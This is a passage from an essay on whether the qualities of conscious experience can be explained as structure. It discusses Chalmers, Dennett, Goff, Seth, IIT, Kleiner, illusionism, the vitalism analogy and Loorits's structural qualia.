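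One attraction of the view is that it would bring experience into line with everything else science studies. *Structural qualia* begins from the widely held position that the natural sciences describe only structure. Scientists can analyse the things that stand in a relation, such as two atoms in a molecule, into further relations. Even if some particles have no parts, we can find out about them only through their effects on other things. Dualists and their opponents can agree about this, and dualists use it to argue that consciousness lies beyond the reach of physical science. *Structural qualia* accepts the point about science but denies that there is more to consciousness than structure.

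Structuralism would make experience easier to explain, but that is not evidence that it is true. The case for structuralism is stronger if we think that nothing else in nature has qualities beyond its structure, because experience would be the only exception if it had them. Some philosophers instead suggest that physical things have an intrinsic nature that physics does not describe, and that consciousness may be our only glimpse of it.

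A second argument is that qualities beyond structure would make no difference to anything. If Ben's experiences had the same relations as Anna's, he would say the same things, choose the same clothes and remember the same sunsets. A structuralist may then ask what it means to suppose that his red is different from hers.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker answered in 1982 by considering an inversion within one person. Suppose that Anna's hues were evenly spaced, and that her red and green changed places overnight. In the morning, each pair of colours would look just as different as before. But she would remember that tomatoes used to look the way grass does now, so it makes sense to say that she has changed. If one person can change like this, it is hard to see why two people could not differ in the same way from birth.

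A structuralist could reply that Anna has noticed a relation, the difference between today's tomatoes and yesterday's. Her experiences over the two days have a different structure from those of someone whose colours stayed the same. I think this is a good reply in Anna's case. It works less well when we compare Anna with Ben, because nobody has both people's experiences and can notice a relation between them. The structuralist then has to say that there is no fact about whether their reds are alike, which her opponent finds incredible.

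The view also has to cover more than colour. Chalmers mentions the experiences of thinking and of recognising a particular person, which are much harder to describe with coordinates. He suggests that a structuralist could take a "thin" view, on which experience consists entirely of simple features such as colour, shape and location. Kleiner doubts whether structural tools can describe the sense of being a self, or the awareness of being aware. These cases don't refute structuralism, because nobody knew how to describe the structure of colour either until psychologists had worked on it for decades. But the general claim goes well beyond the evidence, which comes mostly from simple sensory qualities.

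### Structure inside an experience

So far, "structure" has meant the relations between one experience and others. Supporters of IIT use it to mean the structure within a single experience. According to *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026), the way an experience's own parts fit together makes it feel the way it does, and also explains how it differs from other experiences. Similarly, a chord consists of its own notes rather than its similarity to other chords. C major and A minor sound similar partly because they share two notes.

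Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, summarise IIT's view as "all quality is structure". On this view, the creature with four evenly spaced hues could have a red and a green that are the same distances from everything else but differ in their internal structure, just as two different chords might be equally similar to a third. The creature is therefore a problem for the view that red is a position among colours, but not for IIT.

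Colours are difficult to explain structurally because they do not seem to have parts. Hendren and colleagues accept that red "just feels monolithically red", and that their idea of an inner structure for each colour is only a placeholder. They propose to look for this structure indirectly, starting from people's similarity ratings and the groups of neurons that support colour vision. Researchers would calculate the cause–effect structures of simplified models of those neurons and look for a feature of these structures that reproduces the ratings. If they found one, they could infer that this feature is what the inside of a colour experience is like.

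This result would be interesting, but the inference is weaker than the one for space, because researchers could check it only against the similarities, and several inner structures might produce the same similarities. Hendren and colleagues note that two of these structures might align in more than one way, for instance by brightness instead of hue.

### What Mary could learn from structure

Chalmers's own reason for rejecting structuralism comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Frank Jackson introduced in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white television, but has never seen a colour. When she leaves the room and sees a red rose, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical.

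Chalmers adapts the argument to structure. While Mary is in the room, someone could tell her any mathematical fact about the experience of seeing roses, including its coordinates and its distance from every other colour, and she still would not know what it is like. Telling her that one of the axes measures redness would help only if she already knew what redness was like. Structuralists therefore face a dilemma, because any description Mary can understand in her room leaves out what seeing red is like, and any description she can't understand there isn't purely structural.

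Structural knowledge would still be of some use to her. Suppose that on her release her colour vision is normal, and someone hands her four unlabelled cards coloured red, yellow, green and blue. Because the hues are unevenly spaced, she could name them all. She knows that the most similar pair is yellow and green and the least similar pair is yellow and blue, so the card that belongs to both pairs must be yellow. Its partner in the similar pair is green, its partner in the dissimilar pair is blue, and the remaining card is red. If the hues were evenly spaced, she could sort the cards into two pairs of opposites, but eight ways of naming them would fit what she knew.

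Daniel Dennett similarly argued that Mary would not be fooled if someone tried to trick her with a blue banana, because she knows what effects each colour would have on her. Both cases show that Mary could recognise red once she saw it. But in the card example she has to look at the cards before she can apply her knowledge, and Chalmers's claim is about what she can know beforehand.

Kleiner suggests that if structure is enough to identify an experience, and Mary knows the structure of the experience of red, she might use her neuroscience to reproduce that structure in her own experience without ever seeing a colour. For example, she might stimulate her brain to produce a family of sensations with exactly the right relations. An ontic structuralist would say that she was then experiencing colour. A critic would say that the sensations had the same form as colour but might feel quite different.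 The experiment could not settle the dispute while she remained in the room, but after leaving she could compare the sensation with seeing a red rose, provided that she remembered it accurately.

A structuralist can also accept that Mary learns something when she sees red but deny that it concerns a nonstructural quality. On this view, she gains a new way of thinking about a structure she already knew from the outside. Type-B materialists say something similar about the brain. If the view is right, Mary's inability to work out what red is like from a purely structural description would not show that a nonstructural quality exists. But the structuralist still concedes that the description doesn't tell her what red is like, so an explanatory gap remains even if ontic structuralism is true.

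### Objective phenomenology

In the 1974 article that made "what it is like" famous, Nagel proposed an objective phenomenology, which would describe experiences in terms that make sense even to those who cannot have them, such as describing sight to someone blind from birth. Nagel thought that comparisons like "red is like the sound of a trumpet" were of little use. He wrote that "structural features of perception might be more accessible to objective description", although he thought such a description would leave something out.

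The philosopher Andrew Lee took up the idea in his 2022 paper *Objective Phenomenology*. Kleiner cites the paper when he suggests that structural facts might provide such a description, and that we might even use them to create experiences that approximate what it is like to be a bat.

A blind person can understand that hues form a ring, that orange lies between red and yellow, and that dark yellow looks like a different kind of colour from yellow, while dark blue still looks blue. These are facts about experience, not only about light or behaviour, and she can use them to correct mistakes, such as the claim that purple looks more like green than like blue. But if two families of qualities had the same structure, she could not tell which one sighted people have. An objective phenomenology can therefore succeed without ontic structuralism, as long as we do not expect it to describe everything.

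### Qualities that nobody can compare

Perhaps scientists can also include what a structural description leaves out. Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, calls an aspect of experience "non-collatable" if there is no reasonable way to find out whether two people both have it, and defines qualia as all such aspects. This definition covers the usual examples, private or ineffable qualities, because nobody can check whether other people share them. It also allows that such qualities might be fundamental, or that the brain might be unable to pass on certain information about its own states.

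Nobody can refer to a non-collatable quality in a way that applies to several people. Kleiner argues that this creates an explanatory gap, because a scientific model normally has to mean the same thing for everyone. He tries to get round this using two facts about experience. People can recognise a quality when they have it again, so each person can give it a private label. They can also tell others how their qualities relate to each other, even if they can't describe the qualities themselves.

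Suppose that Anna labels her four hues a, b, c and d, and Ben labels his w, x, y and z. They can exchange their tables of distances but not their hues. If the hues in each table are evenly spaced, eight ways of pairing the labels fit equally well. Anna and Ben cannot establish that any one pairing is correct, so a theory's predictions should be the same whichever of the eight we use. Kleiner argues that non-collatable qualities generally impose such a symmetry on theories of consciousness. In the inverted spectrum, symmetry served as evidence that people's qualities might differ, but here it is a condition that a theory has to meet because nobody can tell whether they do.

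If both tables are uneven in the same way, only one pairing fits, and researchers can refer to "the hue that is 5 from one neighbour and 8 from the hue opposite" in both people. They could then build a theory of how brains produce a hue in that position. The theory would apply equally well to Anna and Ben whether their hues felt the same or Ben's were unlike anything she had ever seen.

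## Does a structural theory change the subject?

A theory that works equally well whether or not hues feel the same to Ben and Anna will disappoint people who wanted to know why red feels the way it does. They may complain that its supporters have changed the subject. In 1995, Chalmers made a similar complaint about papers that begin with the mystery of experience and end with a theory of how people report it, which he compared to a bait-and-switch.

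A theory that leaves out experience is a bait-and-switch only if it also suggests that nothing is missing. The linguist Ray Jackendoff, for example, described computations that underlie consciousness but stressed that how they "project" into experience remains mysterious, so his readers knew what his theory left unexplained.

### Three charges

Critics of structural theories have at least three substitutions in mind, and a theory can be guilty of one without the others.

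The function charge is that a structural theory explains reports or other functions instead of experience. For example, participants in the 93-colour study rated differences between colours on an eight-point scale. Even a complete account of how someone's brain arrives at a rating of 5 would explain only a piece of behaviour, and explaining behaviour is an easy problem.

The quality charge is that structural theories replace qualities with relations. Even if the similarity ratings reflect how colours look, they record only that red looks more like orange than like blue, not what red looks like. The inverted spectrum is one way of making this charge.

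The existence charge is that structural theories replace the question "why is there any experience at all?" with "why this experience and not that one?" A law connecting firing rates with loudness might explain why a tone sounds loud and not quiet, but it would assume, not explain, that we experience the tone at all.

Chalmers mainly brought the function charge against the cognitive theories of his time, and he raised the existence charge against attempts to explain the structure of experience. The philosopher Philip Goff makes a related distinction between two hard problems in *Putting Consciousness First*, a set of replies to his critics. One is that experiences involve qualities, such as the smell of coffee, and the other is that they are experiences for someone. Goff thinks either is enough to refute materialism, but he usually argues from the qualities because they make the difficulty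 more obvious.

### The structure-and-dynamics argument

In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2002), Chalmers gave a general argument that physical accounts cannot explain experience, whatever their details. The philosopher Torin Alter developed it in 2016. Mărăşoiu (2020), in *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited*, discusses Alter's version, which goes roughly like this:

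1. Physical truths are all purely structural.
2. Purely structural truths entail only other purely structural truths.
3. Some truths about experience are not purely structural.
4. Therefore, the physical truths do not entail every truth about experience.

"Structural" here includes dynamics, or how a structure changes over time. Chalmers supports step 1 by pointing out that physicists describe where particles and fields are and how they change. They characterise a property such as charge by its possible values and its effects. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and dynamics, but nothing of a different kind.

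Step 2 allows for surprising results, such as chemistry emerging from physics and biology from chemistry, but these are still complicated structures and patterns of behaviour. Chalmers relies on familiar cases for step 3. Mary could know the structure and dynamics of the whole world without knowing what red is like, and we can conceive of any such structure without experience.

The same argument does not work for life, because our concept of life is a concept of functions. That concept gives us what Chalmers calls a "conceptual hook" for recognising that a system of molecules is alive. He thinks our concept of experience has no such hook.

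As Mărăşoiu notes, the argument challenges only those whom Chalmers calls type-C materialists, who accept that there is a gap today but think that a better science could close it. Materialists like Dennett, who think that only the functions need explaining, reject step 3. Type-B materialists can accept the conclusion, because they never expected to deduce experience from physics.

### Where critics resist the argument

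Mărăşoiu rejects step 1. "A bowl of cherries is on the table" is a truth about physical objects, but nobody can translate it completely into the language of particles and fields. If the lack of a complete translation established a dualism of mind and matter, it would also establish a dualism of cherries and matter.

A defender of the argument can reply that it requires deduction, not translation. Someone who knew where every particle in the kitchen was could arguably deduce that a hollow object held small round fruit. She might not be able to deduce how cherries look or taste, but Chalmers would count that as part of the gap about experience. The reply seems right, as long as step 1 covers only the truths of fundamental physics.

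The philosopher Daniel Stoljar has a more general objection. In *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?*, he considers three meanings of "structural" and contends that the argument fails on each.

On the simplest definition, a structural truth is a truth about relations. But the distances between points entail the shape of the region they make up, and that shape is not a relation between the region and anything else. Physicists may also describe properties that are not relations.

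Derk Pereboom instead counts a property as structural if it consists in relations to other things, or if an object has it only because of how its parts are related. The shape of a brain might be such a property. Under this definition, step 3 requires that some experience, such as the feeling of touching velvet, is not structural. Stoljar replies that we cannot tell by introspection whether the feeling depends on relations among simpler parts. Supporters of IIT could agree, since they think even the experience of red has an inner structure that we don't notice.

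Chalmers later defined structural truths as those we can state using only the vocabulary of logic, mathematics, laws of nature, space and time. But he has also suggested defining space partly as whatever normally causes our spatial experiences. In that case, some truths about space would entail that there are experiences, and the argument would fail.

Several philosophers have tried to repair the argument. Roelofs, in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, keeps the definition of space and adjusts the premise about structure and experience. Chalmers, in *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, instead removes experience from the physical vocabulary. He defines mass, for example, by its role in the laws of physics, such as resisting acceleration, and not by how heavy things feel. He defines space and time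 the same way. He adds that he needs only one truth about experience that physics does not entail. That truth could be that a certain dog is conscious, and nobody defines space by what that dog experiences.

This makes step 3 more secure but step 1 harder to defend, because all of physics now has to fit into a very sparse vocabulary. Stoljar thinks such a description leaves out too much of the physical world, which is close to Newman's objection to Russell. Alter and Pereboom argue that one can reformulate the argument without assuming that physics is purely structural. The argument is therefore still serious, but its supporters have to use "structural" in the same sense in every step.

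### When the structure belongs to experience

The argument is about what follows from physics. A researcher who begins with the fact that orange looks more like red than like blue starts from a fact about experience, so she is not trying to deduce experience from physics.

Chalmers considered whether this kind of structure could help close the gap. He accepted that experiences have structure, both internally and in their relations to one another, but he regarded that structure as distinctively experiential. The similarity between red and orange, for instance, is a similarity between two particular ways things look, and someone could know every formal structure in the brain without knowing about that similarity.

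In the example of the three tones, "louder than" could be only a set of ordered pairs. Firing rates can have that structure, but so can a key, a spoon and a coin, so we learn nothing about experience in particular by finding it in the brain. If "louder than" instead means the way one tone sounds louder than another, it does concern experience, but firing rates alone do not entail it. A structuralist who used the phrase in the first sense for the brain and the second for experience could seem to have closed the gap when she had only changed what the phrase meant.

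Kleiner and Ludwig's condition ties each relation to an aspect of experience, which guards against changing the subject. The researcher then needs a principle, such as structural coherence, to connect that relation with the brain. The structure-and-dynamics argument gives good reason to doubt that she could deduce this principle from physics, but it doesn't undermine her description of experience or prevent her from openly assuming the principle.

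Describing relations does not automatically change the subject. The fact that one pain is more intense than another is about a relation, but as Stoljar points out, it is also about the intensity of pain.

### How three programmes fare

| | Function charge | Quality charge | Existence charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seth's "real problem"** | Applies to parts of it | Applies | He says he is leaving the question aside |
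| **Neurophenomenal structuralism** | Does not apply to its aim, but its evidence comes from reports | Applies if relations are supposed to explain the qualities themselves | Its supporters say they are leaving the question aside |
| **IIT** | Does not apply | Disputed, because its supporters identify quality with structure | Its supporters assume that experience exists |

Anil Seth's book *Being You* begins with the hard problem. Quanta Magazine's *Anil Seth Finds Consciousness in Life's Push Against Entropy* quotes a question from an early passage, "Why do we experience life in the first person?" The book omits an answer, but Seth tells readers openly that he will not primarily try to give one. According to a passage quoted in the review *The "real" problem of consciousness* (2022), explaining why consciousness exists at all should not be the main goal of the science.

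Goff argues that Seth leaves out more than he admits. Goff objects to describing the hard problem as only the problem of why consciousness exists, as if everyone agreed that scientists could explain what particular experiences are like. He thinks a materialist explanation of seeing red would have to convey what red is like in the language of physical science, which he considers impossible. He accuses Seth of the bait-and-switch that Chalmers described, because Seth starts with the felt character of experience and moves to content in a purely functional sense. Goff does not suspect Seth of bad faith.

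Predictive processing shows how such a shift could happen. "The brain predicts a red surface" might mean that the brain anticipates the signals that red surfaces usually produce, or that someone has an experience as of a red surface. Chalmers had warned of this ambiguity in the word "representation". Functional mechanisms can explain representation in the first sense, but only representation in the second sense would explain experience. The function charge therefore applies wherever Seth's explanation moves between the two senses without further argument. It is less convincing against his work on the unity of experience, because he starts with a feature of experience and looks for brain activity that could account for it.

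Lee-Youngzie and colleagues, who support a structural approach, object that the usual comparisons of seen and unseen stimuli replace the character of experience with its behavioural or functional correlates. Neurophenomenal structuralists try to avoid this by making experience the thing to be explained. Paßler and Doerig praise them for their clear hypothesis that similar patterns of brain activity give rise to similar experiences, and think many other theories lack a clear hypothesis. But the similarity ratings structuralists use are also behaviour. If a brain area matches the ratings only because it helps to produce them, researchers may have found the structure of a judgement rather than an experience. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* argues that every stage of research must use first-person methods, because neuroscientists might otherwise be studying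 beliefs about consciousness.

In response to the existence charge, *How-tests* accepts that comparing structures does not narrow the explanatory gap between being conscious and being unconscious, and aims to explain the relations between experiences. Kob hopes that structure can also help to distinguish conscious from unconscious processing in the brain, since V1 carries information about colour without sharing the structure of colour experience. Kob's proposal is compatible with this limited aim, because it may help to locate the processing that goes with a person's colour experience but assumes that she has colour experience.

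The function charge clearly does not apply to IIT, because IIT's supporters do not define experience by what a system does. The quality charge is harder to assess. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, now a defender of IIT, told Goff that Haun and Tononi had explained mathematically what it is like to see a two-dimensional space such as an empty canvas. Goff answered that they might have described the structure of the experience but not its qualities. He argued that if mathematics could capture those qualities, we could use it to explain to a colour-blind neuroscientist what it is like to see colour.

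This example is a good objection to the claim that IIT can explain colour, a claim Haun and Tononi have not worked out, but it is a weaker objection to their account of space. A fairer test would involve someone who had never experienced anything as extended, and it is hard to say what she could learn from a description of overlapping spots. Extension may be the best case for the view that a quality is a structure, because we can notice its parts.

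Goff's criticism also depends on his claim that a theory cannot explain a quality unless its language can convey the quality. He means that people get information from their experiences that physical science cannot express, not that reading neuroscience should make someone see red. A type-B materialist can answer that a physical description might refer to the quality without conveying what it is like, just as "the colour of ripe tomatoes" refers to red even when someone who has never seen red uses the phrase. But the materialist still has to show how the physical description explains the quality.

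### Is it enough to state the limits?

Physicists do not explain why there is matter, and Chalmers pointed out that nobody counts this against their theories. Structural theorists can use this comparison with physics to answer the charge that they do not explain why experience exists. It works best for those who treat experience as basic, as Chalmers and many supporters of IIT do. A researcher who thinks experience depends on ordinary biological processes cannot use it as easily, because biologists do explain why such processes produce what depends on them.

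The comparison also answers only part of the charge. "Why is there any experience at all?" can mean "Why does the universe contain experience?", and a theory of consciousness may no more need to answer that than a theory of matter needs to explain why matter exists. But it can also mean "Why does one brain process come with experience when another does not?" A theory of matter would be incomplete if it could not explain why there was matter in one place and not in another. Supporters of IIT try to answer the second question with their postulates, while a simple match between brain and experience does not answer it.

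A more modest reply is that a theory does not change the subject if it openly limits the question it addresses. *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025) is an unusually clear example. It assumes that qualities exist and that nobody can derive them from structure, and sets out to describe how they correlate with structure. Chalmers accepted a defence of this kind for Crick and Koch, although some readers had thought the two men were claiming to solve the hard problem.

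The reply is fair, but theorists have to state the restriction accurately and keep their conclusions within it. A theorist who sets aside only the question of why experience exists implies that she will explain what experiences are like. If her theory covers only the relations between experiences, Goff's complaint still applies. She can answer it by saying that her theory explains why red looks more like orange than like blue, but not what red looks like. Seth's hope that the hard problem will dissolve goes beyond such a restricted project, so he cannot defend it by pointing to the limited scope of his research.

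### Does an identity need explaining?

Some physicalists think they can answer the existence charge without restricting their claims. If an experience is a physical structure, they argue, there is only one thing, so there is no connection to explain. The philosopher David Papineau compares this with the discovery that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. It makes sense to ask why he used two names, but not why he was the same person as himself.

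Thomas Clark and Valerie Hardcastle made a similar proposal in reply to Chalmers. They argued that when researchers find that an experience and a brain process always occur together, the best explanation is that the two are identical. Clark added that asking how experience "arises from" the brain already assumes that they are different.

In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers answered that we can ask the question without that assumption, for instance by asking "Why is there something it is like to undergo this process?" He called the proposal a "magic bullet" version of the identity theory and argued that scientists have to justify the identities they claim. Geneticists could justify identifying genes with DNA because anyone who knows what DNA does can deduce, without any extra hypothesis, that it plays the role of a gene. Someone who knew all the physical facts could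 also deduce, in principle, that Twain was Clemens.

According to Chalmers, nobody could deduce in this way that a brain state is an experience of red, so the identity has to be an extra principle that nothing else in the theory explains. He argued that elsewhere in science only fundamental laws have this status, and that laws connect distinct things. In his view, a physicalist who calls the principle an identity gets the explanatory benefits of a new law without admitting that she has added anything to her account of what exists.

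Matching structures do not remove this difficulty. Chalmers considered that philosophers might identify physical states with conscious ones because they share a structure, and he thought the same objection applied. The philosopher Kristjan Loorits makes an identification of this kind in *Structural qualia*. As *Approaching the nature of consciousness through a phenomenal analysis of early vision* summarises his proposal, each felt quality is a network of neurons, and a person experiences it when enough of the network becomes active. Someone could accept all the neuroscience and still ask why an active network of that kind is an experience.

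A structural identity has an advantage over the identity in Levine's example, between pain and C-fibres. If researchers identified 93 colour experiences with brain states one by one, they would have 93 unexplained identities. Identifying the whole space of colour experiences with one neural structure would instead let them deduce how the colours are related, including colours they had not tested. Chalmers accepted that detailed facts about experience might follow from a sufficiently systematic identity, but objected that the identity itself would remain unexplained.

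Physicalists have two main ways to respond. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argue that we cannot deduce even the facts about water from the facts of microphysics, in which case experience is not a special exception. Chalmers and Frank Jackson disagree, and argue that the deduction does not require an explicit definition of water. Other physicalists, such as Brian Loar, accept that experience is an exception but attribute this to the way we think about experience. We recognise an experience directly when we have it, so no physical description will seem to entail it, even if it describes that same experience.

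Chalmers thinks that explanations like Loar's fail, though he regards them as the most interesting response and expects more attempts. If one succeeded, physicalists could explain why the identity seems to need an explanation even though it does not. That explanation would come from a theory of how people think about their experiences, not from a closer match between the structures of brain activity and experience.

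## Could the hard problem disappear as structure is explained?

Scientists sometimes stop asking a question without having answered it in its original form. Taking the history of biology as his model, Anil Seth hopes the same will happen to the hard problem and that it will vanish "in a puff of metaphysical smoke" (*On ‘Being You’*, Interalia Magazine).

### The comparison with life

Vitalists believed that physics and chemistry could not fully explain living things, so living things must contain something extra, such as a vital spark. Seth told Sobrado that before this view could fade, biologists had to stop treating life as "one big scary mystery" and recognise that living things have many different properties. They also had to explain, predict and control those properties using physics and chemistry. Once metabolism and reproduction had their own explanations, little was left for a vital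 spark to explain. Seth hopes that studying the properties of consciousness separately will have a similar result, but he doesn't treat it as certain. In *Consciousness*, a review of the field's past 50 years, he writes that today's students might solve the problem or it might turn out to be misconceived.

Chalmers rejected the comparison with vitalism in his 1997 reply to critics. He argued that the vitalists wanted to know how a merely physical system could perform such complex functions. They did not ask why life accompanies those functions, so a mechanism that performs them was a complete answer. Physics likewise explains everything about heat except the sensation of warmth, he said. Physicists can reasonably leave that sensation to a future theory of consciousness, but researchers who study consciousness have no other field to leave it to.

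### What the vitalists believed

The comparison with vitalism is partly a claim about history, which LaPorte (2008) checked against the record in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?* His main opponent was the philosopher John Searle, who had said of our puzzlement about consciousness that "we've been in this situation before in the history of science". LaPorte found that people had used the word "vitalism" for several related claims, which did not all turn out the same way.

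| Vitalist claim | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Only living tissue can produce organic chemicals | Chemists produced them in the laboratory |
| Physical mechanisms alone cannot direct an embryo's development | Biologists abandoned it |
| Special forces maintain living bodies | Nobody found the forces |
| Consciousness belongs to an immaterial life spirit | Biologists ignore it, but some philosophers still defend versions of it |
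| Biology cannot be reduced to chemistry and physics | Biologists and philosophers still disagree |

The claim about organic chemicals took decades to defeat. In 1828, Friedrich Wöhler made urea by heating ammonia with cyanate. The chemist Jöns Jakob Berzelius replied that urea must not be fully organic, and others worried that Wöhler had obtained his cyanate from an animal's horn. In 1845, Hermann Kolbe made acetic acid from purely inorganic materials. Vitalists then retreated to narrower claims, such as Louis Pasteur's view that fermentation requires living organisms.

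The claim about embryos also came from experiments. In 1891, Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a whole animal. He concluded that something beyond physics and chemistry must help direct development.

LaPorte points out that experiments could always have refuted these claims, because they were about which mechanisms exist and what they can do. The hard problem is about how any mechanism could give rise to experience. Some vitalists did raise that question and argued that no materialist could answer it. But they were raising the hard problem itself rather than an earlier puzzle like it, and the discoveries that refuted the other claims did not resolve it.

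This is a serious objection to the comparison, but the history also gives Seth some support. Few biologists followed Driesch even though they were far from understanding development. LaPorte quotes two biologists who wrote in 1983 about how much remained to explain. A question can therefore stop troubling people before anyone has a full answer. It may also seem obvious that life is a set of functions only because biologists succeeded in explaining it that way. Searle said of the old dispute that "now we can't even recover those issues", and perhaps our concept of experience will change as much. Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, also argues, against Chalmers, that the analogy has merit.

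However, changing the concept of experience would not be enough to dissolve the hard problem, because people can lose interest in a good question. Biologists can defend the modern concept of life by listing what organisms do and asking what reason anyone had to believe in anything more. To defend a new concept of experience in the same way, Seth would need to show that a list of functions, or of functions and structures, leaves out nothing real.

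### Dennett's subtraction

Daniel Dennett thought that explaining the functions alone would make the hard problem disappear. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), he imagined a vitalist who calls reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair the easy problems of life. The vitalist claims he can imagine something that does all of these things but isn't alive. Dennett answered that the vitalist can't really imagine this, and that saying he can proves nothing. He thought the same of people who claim they can imagine zombies.

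Dennett also opposed setting the hard problem aside. The analysis of what we see begins on the retina, and no separate task of understanding remains once we have explained all its stages. Brain scientists used to treat vision as though the eyes delivered a picture to a screen in the brain, and the work of understanding it began there. A scientist who postponed the question of how we understand the picture would have created a hard problem of perception. Dennett believed that Crick was making a similar mistake by postponing qualia, and that researchers would create a mystery themselves unless they broke qualia down into functions from the start.

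He supported this by listing what impressed him about his own consciousness, including his delight in some things and dismay at others, sinking feelings of foreboding, and being moved to tears by the memory of a loved one's death. He argued that all of these are functions or dispositions to perform them. "Subtract them away, and nothing is left" except some people's odd conviction that there is a further quality with no power to move us or remind us of anything.

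Chalmers replied that Dennett's list was incomplete. When he examined his own mind, the most obvious things he found were the experience of emotion and the visual field itself, neither of which Dennett had mentioned. He also doubted that a feeling of foreboding is purely a matter of function.

Chalmers then questioned the subtraction with an analogy from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. If we take away a colour's hue, perhaps nothing significant about the experience is left. But colours also have saturation and brightness, so it doesn't follow that colour is only hue. Similarly, experience might be impossible without certain functions and still be more than those functions.

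Dennett also argued that he couldn't identify his own mental states without their functional differences. Chalmers answered that even if functions help us identify experiences, there may be more to experiences than their functions, which seems right.

Chalmers assumed that there was more than function to explain and Dennett denied it, so neither had an argument that the other had to accept. But Dennett called his own position radical and counterintuitive, and Chalmers wrote that a sound argument for that position would resolve the hard problem as well as anything could.

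### Illusionism

Dennett still had to explain why people are so convinced that experiences have special qualities. He later argued that the brain does not convert its signals a second time, into some inner medium of consciousness. He concluded that if qualia are supposed to be states of that medium, they do not exist, although it seems to us that they do. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018), he recommended asking what happens after something reaches consciousness, and called the hard problem a distraction from this question.

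The philosopher Keith Frankish has developed this kind of view under the name illusionism. The Montréal Review's *Brian McLaughlin On the Problem of Consciousness* summarises it as the view that we systematically misrepresent our experiences as having phenomenal properties. Someone with a toothache is in a state that grabs her attention, makes her wince and sends her to the dentist. She also takes this state to have an awful inner quality. An illusionist accepts that she is in the state and that it matters to her, but denies that it has this quality.

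An obvious objection to illusionism is that an illusion is itself an experience, so experience cannot be an illusion. The science journalist George Musser raises this objection in Nautilus' *Is the Hard Problem Really So Hard?*, though he allows that illusionists might overcome it. They can answer that for something to "seem" so is for the brain to represent or judge that it is so, which a brain could do without any special quality. Musser adds that Dennett and other illusionists admit they have not yet explained how we could be so badly mistaken.

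It is also unclear what illusionists can still say about pain. Frankish says that feels are real, but *Are Feels Real?* argues that if illusionism is true, it is a mistake to talk about how pain feels. Frankish's critic in the exchange *Phenomenal Consciousness* maintains that experience has qualities even though nobody yet understands how brain processes entail them.

Seth resists strong illusionism, which holds that function, disposition and behaviour are all there is to explain. He is more drawn to a weaker form, which holds that consciousness exists but isn't what we think it is. His example is the self, which seems to have our experiences but, on his account, is part of them. The weaker view changes what we think needs explaining, but the hard problem remains for experience, whatever it turns out to be.

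### The meta-problem

The meta-problem of consciousness is Chalmers's name for the problem of explaining why we think and say that there is a hard problem. People say that red has a quality they can't put into words, that zombies are conceivable, and that no account of the brain would explain the feel of pain. These statements are behaviour, so the meta-problem is in principle one of the easy problems, and even someone who believes in special qualities can work on it. Chalmers's article on it drew 39 commentaries, to which he replied in *How can we solve the meta-problem of consciousness?* (2020).

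As a partial answer, Seth suggests that we may demand more from an explanation of experience than from one of black holes, without noticing, because experience is much more familiar to us. We don't expect an explanation of black holes to make intuitive sense, because nobody knows what being near one should be like.

A full explanation of why people believe in special qualities could undermine the hard problem itself if the qualities played no part in that explanation. We would then hold the belief whether or not it was true, so holding it would be no evidence for it. By contrast, when someone believes there is a table in front of her, the table is part of the explanation for her belief, because it reflects the light that reaches her eyes.

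A believer in special qualities can answer that her evidence is the experience itself, not her belief in it. A type-B materialist can answer that experiences are brain states, so the explanation does include them, under another description. A solution would therefore strongly support illusionism only if these replies fail. It would still weaken arguments that rely on intuition alone, such as the claim that red could not be a physical state.

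### Loorits and the hidden structure of red

Structural theories could help with the meta-problem, because a quality may seem simple only when we cannot detect its parts. Kristjan Loorits developed a version of this idea in *Structural qualia* (2014), using a partly speculative hypothesis of Crick and Koch.

In this hypothesis, a small group of neurons, probably between 100 and 1,000, represents each aspect of what someone is conscious of. When the activity of the group for red passes a threshold, the person sees red. The group also slightly raises the activity of many connected groups, which correspond to learned and innate associations with red things. None of these groups reaches its own threshold, so the person can't report the associations. But the groups' combined activity is strong enough to affect the parts of the brain that plan speech and action.

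Loorits identified the quality of red with the structure of this network. The person can tell red from green because the two networks affect her differently, but can't inspect either network. Each quality therefore seems simple to her, and she can't describe it to anyone else. Loorits argued that science can explain structures, so the hard problem is solved if qualities are structures.

Loorits borrowed an example from Dennett to show that a seemingly simple quality can have parts. A low guitar note sounds like a single thing. After hearing its overtones (the higher tones that sound along with it) separately, a listener can pick them out in the original note and understand why it sounds as it does. Loorits predicted that a future device could do something similar for red by stimulating the right neurons until some of the hidden associations became conscious. He accepted that finding a quality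 that couldn't be broken down in this way would be evidence against his theory.

The example is good evidence that introspection can miss complexity, but weaker evidence that qualities are nothing but relations, because each overtone has a quality of its own. Loorits replied that most components of red have no felt quality until they become conscious. But then the device would give the person new experiences, and she would have to infer that they had been parts of the old one.

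A 2014 review of *Structural qualia* on the website Conscious Entities objected that Loorits had explained why we think we have qualia (the meta-problem) but not the qualia themselves. A zombie with the same networks would also be unable to report their parts and would insist that red was simple and indescribable.

### What Loorits conceded

Loorits's view shifted over time, according to Closer to Truth's *Loorits's Structural Realism*. In 2019 he still held that brain stimulation should be able to reveal the structure of qualities to the person experiencing them. In 2022 he gave illusionism modest support, provided that illusionists treat how qualities seem as a real feature of the person's perspective and not as a fiction. Later he is quoted as saying that "there is still a hard problem in a sense", because we seem able to experience qualities without being aware of their relational components.

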